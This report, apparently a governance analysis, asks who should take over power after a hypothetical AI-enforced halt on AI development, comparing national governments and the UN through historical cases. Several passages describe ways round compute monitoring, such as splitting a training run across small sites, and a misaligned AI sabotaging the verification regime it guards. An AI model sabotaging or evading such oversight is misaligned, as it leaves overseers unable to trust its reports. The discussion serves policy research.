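# Who should receive power given up after an AI-enforced halt on AI development

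## What is handed over after an AI-enforced halt

An AI-enforced halt is a worldwide stop on dangerous AI development in which an AI system detects breaches and acts against them. Nobody has carried one out. The idea comes from researchers who expect that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably kill everyone if built with present methods, and who doubt that every company and state will hold back. Under their plan, one group builds a powerful AI system that is safe enough for the single job of stopping everyone else from developing dangerous AI. This gives people time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

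A group that used AI to enforce a halt on AI development would have an extraordinary amount of power. If it gave that power up, somebody else would have to take it over, because a halt that nobody runs will lapse. The candidates include national governments, the United Nations, a new multinational body and a global constituent assembly (a gathering with a mandate to write a constitution for the world). In this report, the holder is the group that carried out the halt, the recipient is the institution that takes over some or all of its power, and the enforcing system is the AI system together with its sensors, computers and access keys. What the recipient would get depends a good deal on how the holder acquired its power.

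### The plan behind the question

Proponents call the group's move a pivotal act. The term dates to 2015 and Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). A pivotal act is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". At first "pivotal" covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events. The entry marks the term as guarded, meaning that its definition should not be stretched, because people have a motive to stretch it. For example, a grant-seeker who wants to write about robotic cars and unemployment might argue that the paper bears on human survival because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI.

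A card game illustrates which acts count as pivotal. AI research is like dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, black for a superintelligence that ends badly and red for one that ends well. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes a limited AI system that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, which is roughly an AI-enforced halt. The list includes a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case, though a halt controlled by a world body might resemble one.

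People soon used the term "pivotal act" more loosely. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that others applied it to anything that delays general AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other project will succeed provided humanity survives those six years. Another commenter preferred to drop the term because it nudges people towards heroic interventions, and pointed out that nuclear power plants are kept safe by many layers of ordinary precautions. The point about a second plan matters most for the handover, because a halt is a delay and its worth depends on what people do with the time. Once the holder has stepped down, that is largely up to the recipient.

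Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that whoever first has general AI must use it to do something big enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The chips that train AI are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so he estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the big developers all held back, weaker ones would get there later, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. Building only weak, harmless systems wouldn't help, because somebody else would build a strong one. His stock example of a big enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems train. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop the others, and he thinks no system weak enough to be harmless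 could do it.

The weak point is the assumption that nobody else can halt AI development. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), thinks that outsiders who see good evidence of the danger could regulate AI, and that AI developers should not plan to regulate it by force. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who themselves work at MIRI, favour a halt agreed between governments. They rate the risk of bad lock-in (a lasting regime with harmful values or conditions) as high if a US national project takes control of AI worldwide and as medium under an agreed halt. These are good reasons not to impose a halt unilaterally, but they don't settle what should happen if somebody already has.

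In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an older version of the plan, in which humanity would build an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that keeps things under control while people work on the harder problem. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* lists among its features that it should yield control to another AI at a predetermined time. In the LessWrong discussion *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny*, a commenter who gave the term as 200 years objected that the better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take the very research and prototyping that the Nanny exists to prevent. Handing control to a human institution instead removes only part of the difficulty. Somebody still has to judge when it is safe to start again, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some research close to what the halt forbids.

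Scher and Thiergart (2024) tell a more recent version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as one of three short stories they call plausible but don't treat as their main predictions. In the 2030s an American company builds a system that can automate AI development. The company uses it to solve the key alignment problems and reach superhuman ability, then has the superhuman system run a global monitoring regime that prevents misaligned AI while allowing "democratic access" to advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart expect the system to have much better ideas about monitoring than theirs, but they think implementing those ideas would still take trust, political buy-in and time. They don't specify whom the regime answers to, and the story is consistent with it being the company, the US government, everyone with access or nobody in particular.

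### The running case

In a hypothetical case, a holder of this power has a system that monitors every computing site in the world with 1,000 or more high-end AI chips. The system stops any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above 10^24 operations. (The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model at ten times that figure.) Governments are still in office. The halt has held for two years, and the holder now wants to step down and must hand over everything it has.

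A real holder might not step down. In discussing how a national project might change course towards an agreed halt, Barnett and Scher raise the problem of incentives for people who would have to give up power. The running case assumes the holder acts in good faith, so that the choice of recipient can be considered separately.

A developer could get around the halt by splitting a training run across sites too small for the enforcing system to watch. Suppose a site just under the threshold has 1,000 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a training run gets 40% of that. The site performs 4 × 10^17 operations a second and needs about 29 days to reach the limit. Twenty such sites linked together would need about a day and a half, or about two days if splitting the work wastes 30%. Scher and Thiergart consider a split across twenty data centres with a similar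 penalty, and think a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. The recipient of power would therefore also have to decide how to close this gap.

### Five functions

The holder's power can be divided into five parts: setting the limit, detecting breaches, enforcing the limit, lifting the halt, and any wider power the holder gained along the way. These parts require different skills and raise different objections when the wrong people have them.

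Whoever sets the limit on training computation must keep lowering it or find a better measure. Training methods improve, so 10^24 operations will produce a more capable model in five years than they do today. Barnett and Scher think that the amount of computation is probably insufficient as a proxy for danger for this reason. Whoever sets the limit must also settle definitions on which a lot of money depends, such as which chips count as AI chips and whether two runs that feed into each other count as one.

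Detection means sensors at the sites, records of who owns which chips, and the right to inspect. It can expose secrets even when nobody has broken the rules, since a system that can distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one may also reveal a good deal about the permitted one. The scope of detection also tends to grow. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 high-end chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which is too little to reveal a secret site. They prefer to track the chips themselves from the factory onwards. In the running case, that would solve the problem, but it would also give the recipient a register of nearly every advanced chip on Earth.

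Enforcing means stopping a run. In the running example, the enforcing system shuts down the computation itself, within minutes and without involving a court. Speed is the attraction, but it also means that a mistaken shutdown, say of a weather model or a hospital's servers, takes effect before anyone can object. Whoever receives this power therefore needs some way to hear complaints and put things right afterwards.

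Lifting the halt means deciding to allow the forbidden development again, in whole or in part. A rule must separate this from setting the limit, because a body allowed to raise the limit by a tenth every year could end the halt without ever voting to do so. In the running example, raising the limit above 10^24 counts as lifting the halt, while lowering it or tightening a definition counts as setting the limit. Barnett and Scher describe a halt that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of research. If it does, the people who decide to lift the halt may have been children when it began.

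The wider power is the hardest to define. Any tool that can stop everyone else's AI projects can do other things too. Yudkowsky's own example is a system that can hunt down every GPU. Such a system can also build nanotechnology, and its operators have authorised it to do so. More generally, he argues that skills carry over, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. If he is right, every holder ends up with more power than the halt required. In the running case, the enforcing system got into the control networks of the electricity grids that feed the computing sites, and it can still black out a region. It also has two years of records on the world's computing, and it could do original weapons research if asked.

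The size of this surplus depends on choices the holder made years earlier. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI advises developers to put alignment first and to build the system with the fewest capabilities that will end the period of acute risk. MIRI's reason is safety, since every extra capability is one more thing to align. Following this advice would also leave less to hand over, and less for a bad recipient to misuse.

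### Narrow and broad halts

In a narrow halt, governments stay in place and lose only the ability to do what the limit forbids and some secrecy about their computing. In a broad halt, the holder replaces governments or makes them its subordinates, perhaps because some of them fought back. The running case is a narrow halt. In its broad version, the holder has also disarmed the states that resisted and runs them through its own administrators.

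Barnett and Scher come close to this distinction when they ask for the minimal amount of intervention in other countries that keeps the world stable. They leave the question open, adding that a successful national project could ask its superintelligent AI systems to answer it. Some of the routes to control they list are mild, such as demonstrating what the AI can do or offering other countries a share of the benefits. Others involve cyberattacks, mass persuasion or destroying rivals' nuclear arsenals. The route taken probably determines how much power there is to hand over. States that gave way after a demonstration still have their armies, while states that lost their nuclear arsenals will want them back, or assurances that nobody else has any.

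The meaning of "restored governments" depends on whether the halt was narrow or broad. After a narrow halt, governments are still in office, but a foreign system they don't control operates on their territory and overrules them on one subject. Restoring them means giving them a say over that system or removing it. They do not regain the freedom to train large models until somebody lifts the halt. After a broad halt, restoration means returning displaced governments to power, and it is hard to decide which ones. Some of the displaced leaders will have outlived their terms, and others will have taken power in a coup shortly before the halt. Reinstating everyone who was in office on a certain date would endorse all of them, while calling new elections everywhere would remake the world's politics just as the holder claims to be leaving.

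A narrow halt can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Scher and Thiergart hope that monitoring could focus on roughly the 50 largest data centres, but they think it more likely that monitoring will have to expand over time. If people learn to pool gaming computers for training, monitoring would extend into homes. A recipient that accepts the detection function on narrow terms may be running something closer to general surveillance ten years later.

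### Four tests for a recipient

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to make people obey. The two are usually hard to separate in practice, because rulers whom people regard as illegitimate have trouble getting things done. But an AI enforcement system will stop a training run even in a country where every citizen despises the body that controls the system, so compliance is no evidence that that body has the right to rule.

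Competence is whether the recipient can do the job. For detection and enforcement, this partly depends on whether it can check the enforcing system's work. Scher and Thiergart warn that most verification tools now being designed would probably fail against highly capable AI. Their benchmark for today's strongest attackers is a state operation of roughly 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they think its future equivalent might be 100,000 AI workers at or above expert level. Models from before the halt may well still exist. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system assigned to guard a verification regime would sabotage it. A recipient that can only read the system's own reports would have no way to notice the sabotage.

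A body resists capture if no single member, industry or group of its own staff could gain control of it at the expense of its purpose. Capture would do more harm with the wider power, because a faction that captured the recipient in the running case could black out regions as well as vote on chip definitions.

The remaining test is whether the recipient can keep dangerous development stopped for as long as the danger lasts. A skilled and honest body with the right to decide could still fail by lifting the halt too early, because its members were tired of the burden or afraid of each other. It could also deadlock over lowering the limit while better training methods made it possible to build more capable systems within the existing limit.

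The tests apply to each function separately, and a recipient might do well on one function and badly on another. An agency of engineers could be excellent at detection but the wrong body to decide when to lift the halt. How to weigh the tests against each other depends on how far one accepts Yudkowsky's argument. Someone who accepts it will rule out any recipient that cannot keep development stopped, since on that view a single failure is fatal. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated will worry more about living for decades under a body with no right to its power and, to avoid that, will accept some risk that the halt fails.

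## The case for returning authority to national governments

National governments are the obvious recipients, because they held most of this power before the halt and may still hold much of it. They have courts, police and tax offices, and in many countries voters can remove their leaders. A new body would have to build all of this or rely on governments for it. Suppose the enforcing system in the running case shuts down a hospital's servers by mistake. If the hospital's own government runs the system, the hospital can go to a local judge the next day, and the police will enforce the ruling. If a world agency runs it, somebody first has to write the law, appoint the judges and find a way to make the agency pay.

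People who favour national governments usually also claim that outsiders who control a country have a duty to leave and give its people their power back, and that no world body could govern territory well, even though the United Nations has run a few places for short periods.

### What self-determination requires

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status. Most colonies became independent under this principle, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out its legal standing in *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019). In 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, the United Kingdom detached the Chagos islands from it so that the United States could have a military base there. Mauritian ministers agreed in return for up to £3 million and a promise that Britain would return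 the islands once the base was no longer needed. The Court found that this agreement did not express the people's free and genuine will, because Mauritius was still a British colony. It advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. It relied heavily on a 1960 UN resolution that calls for the transfer of all powers to dependent peoples "without any conditions or reservations".

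The argument applies easily after a broad halt, when the holder is in much the same position as a colonial power, but less well after a narrow halt, when governments never left office. Klabbers (2019) thinks the Court narrowed self-determination to fit decolonisation, so that in other situations it is mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously when one's fate is at stake. If he is right, a government with a foreign AI system monitoring its computing sites can demand a say in how the system works, but has a weaker claim to have it removed.

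The right to self-determination also belongs to peoples, and their governments might not represent them. A people can exercise it by becoming independent, associating freely with another state or joining one, as long as the choice is genuine. By the same reasoning, a people could choose to leave authority over dangerous AI with someone else. The principle counts against anyone who holds that authority and makes this choice for them.

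### Rawls against a world state

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued for keeping political power in separate countries. Following Immanuel Kant, he predicted that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with frequent civil strife as regions tried to break away. He also thought that land and resources deteriorate unless a definite group, such as a people with its own government, is responsible for them and bears the loss when it looks after them badly.

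*Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* gives one reason to expect a world state to become despotic. Rulers with foreign rivals need a prosperous country to keep up with them, so they have reason to leave industry and commerce some freedom, which in time makes the public more enlightened. A world ruler has no rivals and so lacks this reason. If it also had an enforcement system that worked without anyone's cooperation, it would have even less need to keep people content.

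In *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kleingeld objects that Rawls relies on the standard reading of Kant, in which Kant wanted a voluntary league of states and rejected a world federation. She reads Kant as treating the league as a step towards a world federation, which was his ideal. Her objection weakens Rawls's appeal to Kant more than it weakens his prediction about a world state, which has to rest on the history of empires because there has never been a world state.

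More importantly, Rawls was arguing against a world government with all the usual powers, and a body that can only stop large training runs has far fewer. Rawls also denied that states have a right to wage war as they please or to treat their own people however they like. Most liberal theorists go further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, and want global institutions that significantly change the traditional powers of sovereign states. Rawls therefore gives a good reason not to give one world body every power, but little reason not to give it control over dangerous AI alone.

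### Three versions of return

People who want to "give power back to governments" could mean at least three different things.

Under a full return to all states, every government would take over the enforcing system's work on its own territory. This treats states equally and is the easiest version to reconcile with self-determination, but it is poorly suited to the work. A developer who split a training run across twenty small sites could put five of them in each of four countries. Even if every government watched sites that small, each would see only a quarter of the 10^24 operations that the limit allows, and would correctly report that nobody on its territory had broken the rules. Somebody would have to add the four figures together to detect the violation. Lifting the halt is a worse problem, because any government that could lift it at home would in practice lift it for everyone. A full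 return therefore works only if governments also sign something like the agreed halt that Barnett and Scher propose. Whether they would race again instead is a separate and serious question.

Returning authority to frontier states would give it only to the countries able to build the most advanced AI. They are the ones that could break the halt, and half a dozen governments can reach agreement more easily than nearly two hundred. But after two years in which nobody has been allowed to build such a system, deciding which countries qualify would mean guessing from their numbers of chips and engineers. Giving seats only to capable states would also give the others a reason to become capable. A country without a seat would be in as much danger from a superintelligence as a country with one, and would have an enforcement system on its territory that answered to other governments. Excluding such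 countries would be hard to reconcile with even the modest right to be heard that Klabbers describes.

Under a return with an exception, governments would get back everything except authority over dangerous AI. In the running case, the holder would give up its access to the electricity grids and destroy most of its records of lawful computing. Some other body would set the limit, watch for breaches and decide when to lift the halt, and governments could do as they liked below the limit. This keeps the halt intact and takes much less from each country than world government would. Its legal weakness is its resemblance to the Chagos arrangement, in which a departing power held something back with the consent of governments that were in no position to refuse. The history of West Germany shows how a return with an exception can work.

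### West Germany, 1949–1990

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied the country. In the three western zones, delegates from the regional parliaments drafted a constitution, the Basic Law, and the military governors approved it in May 1949. It gave West Germany an elected parliament and a constitutional court. The western Allies let the new government run most of the country's affairs, but under a separate Occupation Statute they kept control of some areas, including disarmament and foreign policy.

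They ended the occupation six years later. The *Convention on relations between the Three Powers and the FRG* (1954), published by the archive CVCE, gave West Germany "the full authority of a sovereign State" over its internal and external affairs. It took effect in May 1955. It came with other agreements signed on the same day in October 1954, including the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), available from German History in Documents and Images. In that protocol, the other members of Western European Union, a defence alliance of seven states, recorded West Germany's promise not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany also accepted supervision. The other members made no such promise, and the protocol only let a majority of them limit the stocks of these weapons that a member could keep on the European mainland.

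Several details of the ban are useful in designing an exception for AI. It had exact definitions, which for example counted uranium as nuclear fuel if more than 2.1% of it was uranium-235, and excluded equipment for civilian research. The alliance's council was responsible for updating these definitions, and West Germany had a seat on it, so it had a say in what its own promise meant. A second list covered other weapons, including long-range missiles, strategic bombers and warships above 3,000 tons. The council could change this list at West Germany's request by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The protocol had no such procedure for the atomic, biological and chemical weapons. A halt on AI could likewise have one set of limits that a council can relax and another that can be relaxed only by a new treaty.

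The promise also left a gap because its wording covered only manufacture. In November 1954 a British MP asked whether West Germany could still hold atomic weapons made by others. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that another protocol already provided an adequate way to limit possession (Hansard, 1954). A halt that banned training above 10^24 operations would leave a similar gap if it did not cover models trained before the halt or stolen since.

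The western Allies kept some rights even after 1955, chiefly over Berlin and over "Germany as a whole", including reunification and a peace settlement. Ordinary disputes under the treaty went to a tribunal of nine, with three members from the Allies, three from West Germany and three neutrals. Disputes about the reserved rights did not go to any court, so West Germany had to trust the Allies on the subjects the Allies cared about most. A body with reserved authority over AI would probably want the same exemption.

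Another reserved power, which concerned the security of Allied troops, had a much better design. It would lapse once German law gave German authorities similar powers and enabled them to deal with a serious disturbance. West Germany could therefore end the reservation by its own efforts, and it did so in 1968, when parliament passed emergency laws despite large protests. Under the Chagos promise, by contrast, the islands would return once the base was no longer needed, but the people who wanted the base decided whether it was needed. In 2016 the agreement behind it was extended for another twenty years. A holder that reserves authority over AI "for as long as it is necessary" is making the same kind of promise.

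West Germany may not have had a free choice about the weapons. The Chancellor made his promise while foreign armies still occupied his country, during negotiations over its sovereignty, so his consent is suspect by the standard of the Chagos opinion. Asked by another MP what pressure had produced the promise, Eden said in Hansard (1954) that there had been none and that it was "a voluntary act by the German Chancellor". Stronger evidence of consent is that Germany renounced these weapons again in 1990, when the wartime Allies gave up their remaining rights and the country reunified. By then it was one of the richest countries in Europe and could have bargained hard. This suggests that governments should confirm the exception again some years after the holder has gone, when they can refuse more easily.

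The comparison makes the AI case look better than it is. West Germany renounced nuclear weapons under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and Allied troops stayed in the country. If every government gives up dangerous AI, none has an ally with a superintelligence to protect it, so each depends on the halt holding everywhere. The three Allies were also established states, prepared to keep exercising their reserved rights for decades. After the holder steps down, there is no equivalent until someone creates or chooses one.

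### Iraq in 2004

In Iraq, a foreign power formally returned sovereignty to a state that had lost much of its ability to govern. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Ward (2005), in *The Coalition Provisional Authority's Experience with Governance in Iraq*, drew on interviews with 113 American officials, soldiers and contractors who served there. The plan was to remove Saddam Hussein and his circle, keep the civil service running and hand over quickly to new Iraqi leaders. There was no backup plan when looters gutted 17 of the 23 ministries and the staff went home.

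The occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority, then removed much of what was left. It barred senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs, and its *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) abolished the army, the intelligence services and the Ministry of Defence, which alone had some 400,000 employees. In a memo written a few days earlier, Paul Bremer, the head of the authority, predicted a good deal of public support but warned that cutting off every military pensioner in such a militarised society could bring serious discontent, terrorism and crime. He therefore proposed to keep paying most pensions and to give most dismissed employees a month's pay. He spared the Interior Ministry because it ran the police and the sewers.

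People still disagree about how much harm these orders did. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation, reports both views. Jonathan Powell, who had been Tony Blair's chief of staff, called the purge of party members a mistake and compared it to the removal of Nazis from office in Germany, which the Americans also had to reverse. The think tank RAND counted 10,000 people who left office in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior jobs that change hands after an American presidential election. *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013), published by the ICTJ, an organisation that works on justice after conflict, blames the purge for the collapse of many state functions. RAND's comparison seems weak, since the permanent civil service stays in place when a new American administration takes over. But the looting came before the orders, so the orders can't explain all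 the damage.

The Authority dissolved itself on 28 June 2004, and the US State Department took over advising the ministries, according to the US Army history *On Point II*. The new interim government was to have full responsibility for governing Iraq, though the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1546 (2004)* asked it not to bind the country beyond its short term. A United Nations account of the Security Council's discussion describes Iraq's sovereignty as "undiluted". Iraq in 2004 formally faced fewer permanent restrictions than West Germany did in 1955, but West Germany could do far more with its sovereignty because it had a working parliament, courts, ministries and police, and six years' practice at self-government.

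West Germany and Iraq are only two cases, so they can't prove much, and they differ in many other ways. West Germany had Allied protection and a strong economic recovery, while Iraq had an insurgency. Still, the contrast should worry a holder after a broad halt. If it has dismissed armies and replaced ministries with its own administrators, it can't restore governments by signing a document, and leaving quickly may be worse than leaving slowly. A narrow halt leaves the ministries in place, which makes this problem smaller and is one of the best reasons to keep a halt narrow.

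### Returning power to autocrats

The most common moral objection is that many of the recipients would be dictators. In the running case, a full return to all states would give each government a register of its country's advanced chips, two years of records of who used them, and a switch to turn off any large site. A dictator could use the switch against an opposition newspaper. The problem would be worse after a broad halt, because the holder would also be putting some dictators back in office.

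Defenders of national governments can reply that otherwise the holder would decide which governments deserve to exist. It is supposed to be giving up that sort of power, and outsiders often use it badly. In Iraq, Bremer's team interviewed hundreds of people and chose a Governing Council of 25. Ward found that many Iraqis saw the council as a puppet, partly because so many of its members had lived in exile, and that its legitimacy problem worsened over time.

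Rawls only partly supports this reply. He wanted liberal countries to tolerate "decent" peoples who have no democracy if they are not aggressive, respect basic human rights and have some real way of consulting their citizens. He did not extend this tolerance to what he called outlaw states. Someone who relies on Rawls can defend returning power to some autocracies but needs another argument for the worst of them.

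After a narrow halt, the objection about dictators is mostly about what the holder adds to their power. A dictator who stayed in office throughout gains nothing from the holder's departure unless the holder gives him its tools. Under a return with an exception, the holder can withhold the switch and destroy the records. The objection is much harder to answer after a broad halt. In Germany, the western Allies insisted on a democratic constitution rather than simply reinstating whoever had been in charge, and this took four years of military government. A holder that wants a similar outcome may have to accept a similar delay and stay in power longer to give it up well.

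### Whether governments could still do the work

The other objection is that governments may no longer be competent to take over. If an AI system does a job well for years, the people who used to do it forget how, and new people never learn. The institution can still look healthy, with a budget and a full staff, even if nobody in it could do the work without the AI.

People could lose the ability to make decisions themselves even if their institutions survive and they spend their days reviewing the AI system's proposals. Reviewing a solution is a different skill from producing one, and people learn to judge hard work mainly by having done it. The hardest decisions, which used to train good judgement, are also likely to go to the AI first, because that is where it helps most. The decline is difficult to notice because reviewers can go on writing sensible comments long after they have lost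 the ability to do the work, and no disaster exposes them as long as the AI performs well. Everyone could see Iraq lose its ministries within weeks, but this kind of loss could go unnoticed until the day of the handover. Keeping a skilled human team in reserve would help, but it will look like a waste of money until the team is needed.

How serious this is depends on how broad the halt is and how long it lasts. In the running case, two years have passed and the AI has done only one job, so judges, tax inspectors and police are as skilled as before. Few governments can catch forbidden training runs, but most never could. If the halt lasts for decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, almost everyone who has ever trained a large model will have retired. If it is also broad, with AI systems running the ministries, governments could lose their ordinary skills too.

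The objection applies to any human recipient, and governments are probably in a better position than a new agency, which would have to recruit from the same shrinking pool. Governments could also address the problem by keeping a team of inspectors who investigate a share of cases without seeing the enforcing system's verdict. An outside group could test the inspectors by planting fake breaches. If it planted twenty a year, inspectors who miss three in ten would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding them all, but inspectors who miss one in ten would still find all twenty about one year in eight. A test of this size would therefore reveal a collapse in detection quickly but could take several years to reveal a slow decline.

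The German clause about troop security suggests a way to tie the handover to these results. The holder could keep detection until a country's inspectors have passed the test several years in a row, then automatically lose its authority there. An independent judge would have to mark the test, since the holder could otherwise keep failing everyone. Governments would also have to pay for inspectors while the AI system was still doing the job well without them, so finance ministries would want to cut the inspectors' funding.

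## The case for the United Nations

West Germany's promise lasted because three established governments were prepared to hold the reserved powers for decades. After an AI-enforced halt, the United Nations is the only existing body that could hold such powers for the whole world without a new treaty. It has 193 member states, a charter in force and a Security Council that can bind every member, and it has governed territories and then left them. Supporters of the UN can admit that it is slow and short of money, and still point out that a new body would start with no members, legal authority or record.

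The UN's most important strength is the Security Council's power to bind member states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their other treaties. If the Council finds a threat to peace, Chapter VII lets it order members to cut off a country's trade or communications, and authorise force if that fails. The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly, applying it in 2014 to an Ebola epidemic. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. An order requiring states to ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations would be fairly similar.

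The Charter also helps with consent, which was the weak point of the Chagos and West German arrangements. Governments accepted these duties when they joined the UN, so the holder did not impose them. But most of today's members had no part in drafting the Charter, and joining meant accepting the privileges of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a member.

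### Which organ could take which function

The Security Council is the natural recipient of the power to enforce the halt and to lift it, because it is the UN organ that can bind states. It has ten elected members besides the permanent five, and it could accept the task by passing a resolution, without amending the Charter.

The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, has the best claim to speak for the world's governments. But outside the UN's own affairs it can usually only make recommendations. It controls the UN's budget, though, so it could refuse to fund a programme it opposed.

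The Secretariat, meaning the Secretary-General and the UN's staff, could run day-to-day detection. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the staff to take instructions from any government. The Security Council's five permanent members still have power over the Secretary-General, because the General Assembly can appoint only someone the Council recommends, and each of the five can veto a candidate.

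A new specialised agency, like the World Health Organization (WHO), could hire engineers and would probably be best at detection. States would have to join it, though, and they could leave, as the United States has left the WHO. The UN Charter, by contrast, has no withdrawal clause, and the one country that announced it was leaving the UN, Indonesia in 1965, returned the following year. In most respects, such an agency would be like a new multinational body set up outside the UN.

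The Trusteeship Council's past work resembles this handover, but the UN Charter would limit its role. The Council supervised eleven territories that other countries were preparing for self-government, and it suspended work in 1994 after the last of them, Palau, became independent. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, proposed reviving it as a trustee for the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. But Article 78 of the Charter rules out trusteeship over UN members, so the Council could not take charge of the countries whose governments the holder displaced in a broad halt. Its membership formula balances states that administer trust territories against states that don't. No state administers one now, so only the five permanent members of the Security Council are left, and they decide by simple majority. World leaders agreed in 2005 to delete the Council from the Charter but have not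 done so.

None of these organs has a good claim to the wider power. The Security Council is the most worrying candidate because Article 41 already lets it order the interruption of a country's economic relations and communications, so it would have a lawful use for a switch that blacks out a region.

### How the UN would vote to lift the halt

Suppose that in the running case the UN has been in charge for ten years, and some researchers now think training runs of 10^25 operations are safe.

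Lifting the halt in the Security Council would take nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. An abstention isn't a veto, so in theory nine elected members could lift the halt while all five permanent members abstained. In practice, one vote against from Washington or Beijing would keep the halt in force. Elected members have less power and are easier to sway, partly because richer countries have bought their votes with aid.

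The veto would protect the halt only if the resolution made the halt continue by default. If the Council authorised it for five years at a time, each renewal would need nine votes, and any permanent member could end the halt for everyone by vetoing a renewal. The Council has made sanctions the default before. Its 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so the United States and Britain could keep them in place long after other members had tired of them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a party could complain, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them off, a vote any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China.

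Lowering the limit is harder. It would also take nine votes and no veto, and a permanent member whose companies made money from models trained just under the limit could block it. If training methods became three times as efficient every year (an invented figure), after five years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 at the start, and the halt would be over in practice though still legally in force. The original resolution could instead cut the limit by a fixed fraction every year unless the Council voted to stop the cuts. The veto would then protect the cuts, but one permanent member could also keep them going if they proved too harsh.

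A permanent member could also veto punishment for its own breaches. Plans to control nuclear weapons have faced this problem from the start. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over such punishments, and the Soviet Union refused. The problem partly disappears in the running case, because the enforcing system stops a forbidden run within minutes under standing orders, without a vote. A guilty permanent member would need nine votes, and no veto from the other four, to make the system stop enforcing the halt.

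In the General Assembly, decisions on important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and no member has a veto. If all 193 members vote, 129 votes are needed. If 50 abstain or stay away, 96 are enough, which is slightly less than half the membership. The 129 least populous members have about 8% of the world's people, so a coalition of small states could outvote every country with large computing sites.

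Some evidence suggests the Assembly might want to lift the halt early. Before the UN's first big meeting on AI governance in 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. But those submissions were about AI in general, and governments might vote differently on a technology they believed could kill everyone.

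An Assembly vote would not bind anyone by itself, but the Council could give it force by writing into its own resolution that the halt ends only if the Assembly also votes to end it by a two-thirds majority. Ending the halt would then require the agreement of the great powers and most other states, which is probably the strongest safeguard the present Charter allows.

### Changing the Charter

More ambitious plans, such as removing the veto or giving the Assembly power to bind states, would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of all members must adopt an amendment, and then two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a conference to review the whole Charter. The permanent members can't veto the conference, but any one of them can block its proposals, which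 need the same ratifications.

Members have amended the Charter only three times. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet within two years all five permanent members had ratified the change. Great powers do sometimes give way to a large majority. However, that amendment did not affect their veto, and it is hard to see why they would ratify one that weakened it. The holder could press them to, since it can switch off their computing sites, but their consent would then be about as free as that of the Mauritian ministers in 1965.

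### East Timor and Kosovo

In 1999 the UN took over the government of two territories within a few months of each other. These two cases are the best tests of whether it could run something on the holder's behalf.

Indonesia had occupied East Timor since 1975. In August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence in a UN referendum. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and wrecked most of the territory's buildings. An Australian-led force restored order. In Resolution 1272 the Security Council gave a UN administration all legislative and executive authority, including over the courts, and authorised up to 8,950 soldiers and 1,640 police for a population of under a million. The administration held elections in 2001 for an assembly that wrote a constitution, and East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002.

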